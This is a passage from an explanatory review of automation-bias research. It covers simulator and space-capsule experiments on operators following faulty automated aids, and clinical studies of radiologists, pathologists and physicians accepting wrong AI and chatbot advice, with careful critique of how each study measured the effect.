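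Some evidence points in the opposite direction. In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues used a similar task to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the second aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues are cautious about this result because the veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups worked under different time pressure. Practice also had strong effects. Still, people may well check a diagnosis more carefully if the machine is about to act on it.

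### Beyond an hour in the simulator

In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes. An operator whose aid almost never fails, as with the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver, has more reason to trust it and less practice at catching its mistakes. The 41% and 65% are therefore evidence that people defer to automated aids, but not estimates of how often they do so in a cockpit.

The rates also vary a lot between similar experiments. Bahner and colleagues ran two studies with an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Manzey and colleagues report that people tended more to accept diagnoses without proper checks if they had never seen the aid fail, for example in training. In their own second experiment, failures affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses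 did.

In any experiment with planted failures, each failure a participant notices can make them more alert to the next, so a session with many failures may understate how far people defer to an aid that has always worked. Experimenters can reduce the problem by planting a single failure late in the session, but then they get only one observation per person and need many more people.

Low stakes could have raised the error rates among Skitka's students. They took part for course credit and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button, so they had less reason to check than a pilot with passengers aboard.

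Professional pilots take simulators more seriously than students do, but they also bring habits from their training. Most pilots encounter engine fires only in training, where a fire warning nearly always means that the instructor has set up a fire. Some of Mosier's pilots may have shut down the engine because they were used to doing so in a simulator.

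## Why do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Simulator habits might explain why some pilots shut down a healthy engine, but they can't explain why Skitka's students followed a message that a gauge on the same screen contradicted. A student may never have looked at the gauge, may have looked without noticing what it showed, or may have read it and decided that the message was more likely to be right. All three lead to the same wrong button press, so researchers who want to tell them apart have to record what people look at before they decide.

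### Not looking

In Bahner and colleagues' two life-support studies, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening the system's readings, and the researchers recorded whether they had opened all the readings they needed.

Manzey and colleagues, summarising both studies, report that people who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally not checked it properly. Only a minority of those who had opened all the information they needed made the error. Most of the errors therefore seem to have come from a lack of information, and few from choosing badly between conflicting information.

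Moray objected that a missed signal does not prove that someone checked too little. Bahner's team partly met this objection by measuring the checking itself, comparing what each person opened with a list of what a full check required. This comparison does not show how much checking was reasonable.

### Looking without taking it in

The space-capsule experiment by Manzey's team used a version of the same task, but most of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked it first. The screen hid each reading until a student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the computer logged which readings each student opened. The 56 students had spent a session learning the system and had passed a test on it. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

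The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Only seven of the 18 students who followed the aid had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

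While the aid was working properly, the students who later caught the error and those who missed it spent about equally long on each reading. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace.

Manzey's team suspected that the second group had checked the diagnosis without paying attention to what they saw. But a student who noticed the contradiction and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down either. To test which explanation was right, the team ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the aid that carried out repairs itself once they confirmed its diagnosis. The aid again gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings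 related to one another. A student who had noticed the contradiction and dismissed it should have been able to describe it.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. The errors in the two experiments break down like this:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report them correctly | 11, not separated | 4 |
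| Had opened them all and knew they contradicted the aid | (included above) | 1 |

Four of the five who made a full check could not say correctly what they had seen. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled every reading they needed. The one student who followed the aid despite knowing about the contradiction could not clearly explain why.

Three of the four forgetful students said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. A standard flow was a sign of the fault that the aid had wrongly named, so they may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, which would be a different failing from inattention. However, someone who had paid no attention might also guess that the flow was normal.

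The evidence for "looking but not seeing" is thin, because it comes from only four people and a log of mouse clicks, which can't show where they looked. An eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which Manzey's team cite, fills part of this gap. Pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

### Do people give the computer's word more weight?

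Only one student in the second capsule experiment clearly discounted evidence against the aid. Skitka had tested for discounting differently, using written scenarios that presented the computer's information and the gauges' information side by side. Participants didn't have to seek out the gauge information, so any preference for the computer would have to come from how they weighed the two sources.

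In the first scenario, 70 students imagined they were flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down. They made this choice 18 times, with different accuracy figures for the computer and the gauges, and with the nearest airport either close or far away. The accuracy figures were 50%, 80% and a top level that Skitka's report gives as 99% in some places and 90% in others.

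The average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was. They showed no significant preference when the two sources were equally reliable.

Skitka argued that people use other information sensibly once they have it, and concluded that they make commission errors because they fail to look at it. This fits Bahner's results well but the capsule experiments less well, because students could hardly miss a contradiction that the scenario spelled out. The scenarios also had no time pressure and gave each source's reliability as a percentage, so people who weigh evidence well in them may still do it badly when a fire message appears on the screen.

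The average of 0.01 also hides differences between people. Scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, so one group followed the computer in about two-thirds of their choices and another followed the gauges about as often. Skitka looked for personality traits that might explain this. Closed-minded students leaned slightly towards the computer in the airliner scenario. In two later scenarios, students' choices were linked instead to intolerance of ambiguity and then to a preference for order. These links may well be due to chance, because Skitka tested about ten traits each time and a different one was linked in each scenario.

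### Acting to be on the safe side

In the simulated flight, the aid's messages were usually instructions to act, while the gauge readings usually meant that students should do nothing or do something else. Some students may have followed the aid because they preferred action to inaction, not because the message came from a computer.

Skitka's other two scenarios tested this by having one source indicate a need to act while the other indicated that all was well. In one scenario, 69 students imagined driving home in a new car. Half read that the car's computer had warned of an overheating engine and advised them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. The other half read that the gauges showed overheating but the computer had detected no problem. In the other scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor and had to decide whether to shut it down. The computer and the gauges were each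 correct either 80% or 90% of the time.

People tended to follow whichever source told them to act, and neither scenario produced an overall preference for the computer. In the reactor scenario, students shut down the reactor in a little over two-thirds of their choices, whether the computer called for the shutdown (average score 0.36) or the gauges did (−0.38). The tendency was stronger when overheating would endanger the public. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

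Skitka calls this an action bias, because people sometimes acted against the more reliable source. But it can make sense to act on the less reliable source if a mistake in one direction costs much more than a mistake in the other. Suppose the computer is correct 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are correct 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If overheating was as likely as not to begin with, and the two sources fail independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

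(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

Many people would accept a power cut of a few hours to avoid a 31% chance of releasing radioactivity. If the initial chance of overheating were only one in 1,000, the 31% would fall to about 0.04%, and the case for a shutdown would be much weaker. The students did not know how common overheating was, so it is hard to call their choices irrational.

A preference for action could explain some of the cases in which pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. It can't explain omission errors, in which people do nothing, or the errors in the space capsule. In the capsule, something had broken each time and every student had to order a repair, so those who followed the wrong diagnosis were no more active than those who rejected it.

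### Handing over responsibility

People might also check less because they feel that the job belongs to the machine. After the simulated flights, Skitka asked the students whether they agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The more they agreed, the more errors they had made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The second is the strongest link with errors that she reports. But this does not show that feeling less responsible caused the errors, because a student who had pressed whatever button the aid named could agree simply because the statement described what they had done.

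Psychologists have found something similar among people. They call it "social loafing," the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Her own experiment with two-person crews suggests that people may loaf when they work with an automated aid too. She compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, or 31%, which was no better than the students flying alone. If the two members had watched independently, and each as well as a student alone, both would have missed only about 10% of the events. Each member of a pair may have relied on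 the other, or both may have relied on the aid. The co-pilots also had less attention to spare, because the experimenters had given them a sheet of multiplication problems.

If people check less because they have handed over responsibility, telling them that the decision is theirs should make them check more. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring with an AI system, compared a group that received this message with a control group and a third group that was told the system could make errors. On the third level of the available data, the responsibility group clicked an average of 1.84 times, compared with 1.71 in the control group and 3.09 in the group told about errors. Clicks varied widely within each group, but the responsibility message seems to have had little effect, much like the demands for accountability in Mosier's study of pilots. Both results count against the responsibility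 explanation, though telling people they are responsible may not be enough to make them feel responsible.

### Does checking wear away with use?

A shift of attention away from a task the machine seems to be handling could explain both why people fail to look and why they fail to take in what they see. Parasuraman and Manzey base their attentional model on this idea in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency and automation bias arise from an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and report that simple practice does not overcome it.

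In their 2012 paper, Manzey's team describe how users' attention might decline over time. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it a little more and puts a little less effort into checking. If the aid is reliable, skipping a check usually does no harm, so the user learns that checks are unnecessary and skips more of them. This loop reinforces itself, and other researchers have described a similar process as "learned carelessness". When the user notices a failure, a second loop begins that reduces trust and brings the checking back. Manzey's team expected this second loop to be much stronger.

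Their second experiment tested both loops. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. These are the numbers who followed the final wrong diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

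An early failure clearly helped, since only two of the 44 students who had seen one made the error, compared with nine of the other 44. In the two groups with the longer session, students who had seen a failure also checked more. They opened 97.4% of the readings needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other students. Trust slowly recovered as the aid went on working, but the students who had seen it fail kept up their checking.

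The evidence for the first loop is much weaker. Trust rose as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had seen five, and if anything made fewer. They also did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening some readings, but only those that were useful but not essential. Manzey's team regard this as an improvement in efficiency, which seems right.

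This does not rule out a slow decline in checking. Manzey's team point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work, and their longest session with the aid lasted about two hours. But the experiment does show that people can follow a wrong diagnosis after only five correct ones, and some seem to be careless from the start.

### Errors without trust

In the attentional model, people check less when they trust an aid. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that an aid can cause people to miss things even if they don't trust it. The paper's account covers omission errors with alerting tools. Its main example is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A specialist, called a reader, looks at the image and the marks and decides whether to recall the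 patient for more tests.

They describe three ways the software could make a reader miss a cancer it has not marked. The reader might search the image less thoroughly. She might see something suspicious but change her mind because the software has not marked it, although its makers did not intend the lack of a mark to count as evidence. Or, when the software gives no prompt, she might start to require stronger signs of cancer before she recalls a patient.

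The last of these can happen because a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. Suppose a reader can recall 50 women in every 1,000. Without the software, she recalls the 50 whose images worry her most. With it, she recalls ten women she would have passed if the software had not marked their images, so she drops the ten who worried her least from her original 50. If one of the women she drops has a cancer that the software did not mark, the reader will miss it because of the software. This can happen even if she searched the whole image, saw the suspicious area and thinks poorly of the software. She may also be finding more cancers overall than she did before.

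False alarms can do similar harm. Designers usually want a tool to catch as many real problems as possible, but a tool that catches more also tends to raise more false alarms. The reader has to work out why each mark is there, which takes time and attention away from her own search. If a correct mark appears among several obviously wrong ones, she may dismiss it too and miss a cancer the software found, which is the opposite of deferring to it.

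Alberdi and colleagues include complacency among the causes. They suggest that people compare their trust in the tool with their trust in themselves, and hand over the parts of the job they think the tool does better. But they add that people may also rely on a tool they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better evidence. They also regard some reduction in searching as rational, because if the software rarely misses a cancer, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one.

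Their account is a useful warning against treating every miss with an aid as a sign of blind trust. As an explanation, it is weak because it covers so many routes to an error that almost any result would fit one of them. They base the account partly on their own research on mammograms, but they present the three main routes as conjectures and do not estimate how much each contributes. The account does not directly conflict with the space capsule results, which concern commission errors.

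Wickens and Dixon also doubt that complacency is the right explanation. According to Alberdi and colleagues' account of their view, operators know the aid is unreliable but choose to depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other tasks. They are most likely to do this when they have a lot of work. This view is close to Holstein and colleagues' case for rational deference.

Some of the results fit this view. Skitka's students underestimated how reliable their aid was and still followed it. In the first capsule experiment, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, and those with the most automated aid got better at recording it on time as soon as they had the aid. They seem to have used some of the attention it freed. Skitka's students showed no significant gain of this kind on their joystick task.

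A deliberate decision to save effort is also a better explanation for skipping a check than for making one and still missing the error. The students who opened every reading had already done most of the work of checking. If they had then decided to ignore the readings, they should have been able to say that they didn't know the nitrogen flow, but three of them reported a normal value.

### Several tasks or costly checks?

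If people defer to save attention for other tasks, they should stop deferring when they have only one task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. The early experiments could not show whether the same is true of automation bias, because nearly everyone in them had more than one task. Skitka's students also had to attend to the joystick, and those in the capsule had to keep the gas records and click an icon about twice a minute.

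Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and also found automation bias in single tasks. In these tasks, people typically made a diagnosis rather than monitored a process, and the aid's output was complex to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Either several easy tasks or one difficult check can create a heavy load.

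The first capsule experiment offers some direct evidence that people check less when checking is more work. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a full check required two readings, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and see what happened. The students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip these adjustments. The differences were small, and the students also had other tasks to do, so the experiment can't show whether the extra work alone is enough to make people check less.

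People can skip a check or get it wrong even when it takes little effort. Skitka's students followed wrong directives that they could have caught by glancing across the screen. If Lyell and Coiera are right about cognitive load, the students did this because their other tasks had already used up their attention. That is plausible, but hard to test if researchers infer a heavy load from the same errors that the load is supposed to explain.

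In a prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues changed the workload by varying the complexity of the task and interrupting some of the medical students. They expected both changes to increase automation bias, but neither affected the number of errors. Perhaps the interruptions were too mild, or the students had enough time to recover from them. The more complex tasks may also have been harder in general without making any single alert harder to check against the drug reference. If so, the experiment tested the effect of a heavier workload but not the effect of making alerts harder to check.

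The review can't settle the question because the experiments it compares differ in much more than the number of tasks and the difficulty of checking. Lyell and Coiera also found that few of the studies had tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group. This matters especially for the single-task studies, because a diagnosis that is hard to verify is often also hard to make without automation.

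## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Researchers still quote an early estimate that wrong advice from a computer raises a clinician's risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The estimate appears in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review, and is based on only four studies. In three, participants interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, either alone or with a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders.

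Across the four studies, participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The 26% is a relative increase. The absolute increase is about 12 percentage points, so most of the errors would have happened without the computer. Only two of the four studies found a clear increase on their own.

Goddard considers negative consultations, in which someone gives up a right answer after wrong advice, the clearest measure of automation bias. Four other studies reported them in 6% to 11% of cases. None had a control group, so some people might have changed their answers without any advice. The programs also helped people reach right answers. In one of these studies, participants gained a right diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost one in 6%. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers went from right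 to wrong.

Results were less consistent for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as the mammogram software that Alberdi and colleagues studied. In four of the studies that Goddard reviewed, inaccurate marks lowered both sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that readers catch) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that they clear). In four others, sensitivity rose while specificity fell. Some studies found no automation bias. In one of these, readers could easily dismiss the software's false marks because the marks were generally in different places from the readers' own false alarms.

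In a 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students worked both with and without alerts. *Black Box Warning*, a later article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, reports that wrong alerts led to more prescribing errors overall. However, students have less experience than practising doctors to help them judge an alert.

### Planted errors on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found much larger effects. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

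| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they overstate the harm from wrong advice. As in the eardrum experiment, the comparison is with correct advice, so part of the gap is the missing benefit of that advice. The 12 mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder than the other 28. Still, it is hard to believe that these radiologists would have graded only a fifth or a quarter of the 12 correctly on their own, so much of the gap is probably harm.

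A wrong grade also does not always change a patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, groups grades 1 and 2 as benign and grades 4 and 5 as malignant because of what they imply for treatment. If a radiologist follows the AI's advice and changes a grade from 1 to 2, the error may not affect the patient, but changing a 4 to a 2 may mean missing a cancer.

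### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Doctors who have learned how AI goes wrong might be better at resisting wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half could see the chatbot's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

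Three physicians scored the quality of each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 points for diagnosis. The effect on people who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

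Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to automation bias. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard.

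As in the mammogram experiment, the control group was offered correct advice, so some of the difference could come from losing that help rather than from being misled. An earlier trial suggests that this part may be small. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and conventional resources, and gave half of them access to GPT-4 as well. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If a good chatbot helps physicians this little, Qazi's control group would have scored nearly as well without one, and most of the 14 points would be harm. But Goh's physicians had to question the chatbot themselves, while Qazi's could consult a recommendation for each case, which is easier to benefit from.

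### Accepting advice that looks doubtful

People can also follow advice that they trust less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. Every case came with a recommendation that ChatGPT had drafted in advance, and 11 of the 21 recommendations (52%) were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been correct, and won or lost ten points.

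The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The 50% acceptance rate for wrong recommendations is slightly too low, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

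The feedback makes this result surprising. Halfway through, everyone had seen the AI fail several times, yet average trust fell by only about 0.03 points per case. In the space-capsule experiment by Manzey's team, a single failure at the start prevented nearly all later errors. But the engineering students in that experiment could open readings that exposed a wrong diagnosis. The nurses had only a short description and their own knowledge, so it was harder for them to tell when the AI was wrong, even if they knew it often was.

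For the same reason, the 50% is not a rate of automation bias. The participants never gave a diagnosis of their own, so nobody knows how many would have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. Nurses often assess patients and decide when to call for help, but the researchers did not set out to test whether they could diagnose independently. The participants also came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials.

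### Reversed answers and shifted estimates

Asking people for their own answer first solves part of this problem. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 40 radiographers and 54 student radiographers, who looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave a first answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI model, and later saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. They could revise their answer after seeing the heatmap and again after seeing the diagnosis.

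The study used a real model and its actual errors. The model had performed well on laboratory test images but was wrong on 9 of the study's 21 examinations (43%), which came from a hospital in Australia. The feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but it did not help when the model was wrong, and it did not help students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the model fell as the study went on.

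Each participant judged only three examinations, so they had little chance to learn where the model tended to fail. The survey also repeatedly asked whether the AI had changed their mind, which could have made them more willing to switch or more determined to stand by their first answer, and neither effect would occur in an ordinary clinic.

A yes-or-no diagnosis can only switch or stay the same. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues gave percentages, which can also move part of the way towards the AI. This allowed the researchers to measure anchoring separately from automation bias, which they counted only when wrong advice moved a right estimate across the 25% threshold. For anchoring, they began with the weight of advice:

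w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the final one. A pathologist who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This does not count as automation bias, because both estimates are above 25%. A move from 20% to 30% is just as large, but it counts if the true value is below 25% and the AI's estimate is above it.

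The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and very inaccurate on the rest. Wrong advice reversed a right answer in only 7% of all estimates, but the AI influenced the percentages much more broadly. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the pathologists' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. There were 19 reversals in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the reversed estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it.

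A weight of 0.44 is less clearly a bias. If an adviser is about as good as you are and makes different mistakes, it is sensible to give the advice half the weight. Rosbach's team cite this as the rational benchmark, and note that people typically give advice only about 30%. The estimates still moved towards the AI's when its advice was poor, though less strongly, and this is better evidence of bias.

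The weight may also overstate the AI's influence. The AI and the pathologists were estimating the same true percentage. A pathologist whose first estimate was much too low would probably have given a higher one two weeks later, closer to the AI's, even without seeing the AI's estimate.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Most of these errors followed a wrong suggestion. An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast-screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years of experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a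 false alarm in another 14, so it was wrong in 47% of the set.

On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers did better with the AI on cases where it raised false alarms, with their specificity rising from 21% to 39%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on one healthy woman's mammogram when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it displayed three false marks.

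So the readers were not simply following the marks. Their eye movements also changed very little. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity.

A better explanation may be that readers start to require stronger signs of cancer before they recall a patient, as Alberdi and colleagues proposed for this kind of software. This would explain both the increase in missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. The readers may also have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that a woman was healthy. Since everyone read the cases without the software first, the experiment can't rule out that they would have become stricter the second time anyway.

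### Clinicians who give AI too little weight

In other experiments, clinicians gained little from an accurate model. GPT-4 working alone scored a median of 92% on the cases used by Goh and colleagues, so the physicians could have gained a lot by adopting more of its answers. The study did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

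In 2025, Küper and colleagues reported that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. These results fit a wider pattern of algorithm aversion. The trade magazine Medical Economics, covering an essay on medical AI, reported that about 75% of studies on this aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. That figure doesn't measure how often doctors reject good advice, because it counts studies rather than decisions.

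Doctors can give an AI too little weight overall and still make errors because of its advice. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, the AI estimates 80%, and the best combination of the two is 50%. If she settles on 35%, she has underweighted the AI. But if the patient is healthy, the AI has moved her 15 points in the wrong direction, which might be enough to make her prescribe an antibiotic.

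The same people can also accept wrong advice in some cases and reject correct advice in others. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. In the pathology study, people rarely crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Rosbach's team concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias in that study.

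### What explains the spread?

The newer studies differ in most of the features that affect the result:

| Study | Compared with | Wrong advice | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct advice | 12 of 40 cases | Simulated AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | Correct advice | 3 of 6 | Real chatbot, planted errors |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Correct advice | 11 of 21 | Prepared chatbot text, planted errors |
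| Rainey and colleagues | Own first answer | 9 of 21 | Real model |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Own answer two weeks earlier | Large errors on about half | Real model |
| Taib and colleagues | Own answer six weeks earlier | 28 of 60 | Real commercial AI |
| Goh and colleagues | No chatbot | No planted errors | Real chatbot |

Differences in baseline explain part of the spread, since comparing with correct advice usually gives a bigger effect than comparing with unaided work. They can't explain all of it, because the breast-screening readers lost 32 points even compared with their own unaided work.

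Expertise also affects how often clinicians follow wrong advice. In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessel walls, on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. In the pathology study, more experienced participants also relied on the AI a little less.

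In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to assess children's records for autism, half of the time with a real AI tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. The tool was wrong on two of the eight records. When it was wrong, trainees were never right, and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the tool was right (56%), which suggests that the cases differed in difficulty or that there were too few decisions to conclude much.

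Experience did not protect Taib's readers from missing cancers, and it only partly protected the most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment. One possible reason is that some errors are harder to check for than others. An expert can look at a marked blood vessel and see that it is harmless, but without a mark, the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as before. Sánchez similarly suggests that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so even a physician who wants to check it may have no quick way to do so. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why experts dismissed false aneurysms and still missed cancers.

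Goddard found that inexperienced users were more prone to automation bias but also improved most overall with decision support. A hospital that kept trainees away from AI to protect them from its errors could therefore lose more than it gained, depending on how often the AI was wrong.

The timing of the advice may matter too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear effect of timing in their re-arrest experiment. If timing does matter in medicine, studies in which clinicians give an answer before seeing the advice, such as Rainey's, may understate how far clinicians defer.

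Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by similar amounts under both labels. This suggests that at least part of what the other studies call automation bias is a general tendency to take advice when a case is uncertain.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

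A hospital can't use these percentages to predict how often its doctors will follow wrong AI advice. The most obvious reason is that researchers include many AI errors in their experiments, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the Dratsch experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

In Taib's set, the AI had missed the cancer in 14 of 60 cases, or 233 per 1,000. In a real breast screening programme, only about eight women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds or that appears before the next round. Suppose the AI fails to mark two of those eight, and readers' sensitivity on those two falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the experiment. The readers would then miss about 0.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, which is serious in a national programme but much smaller than a 32-point fall in accuracy across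 all the women screened.

Even this estimate assumes that people react to rare errors as they do to common ones. Clinicians may well be less alert if the AI has been right for months, as the crew of the Royal Majesty were with their GPS, so the laboratory rates could be too low. They could also be too high, because a wrong answer in an experiment doesn't affect a patient, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor can learn by examining someone or ordering another test. The direction of the error may differ between clinics. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that current evaluations often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't, and they want researchers to look beyond trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task.

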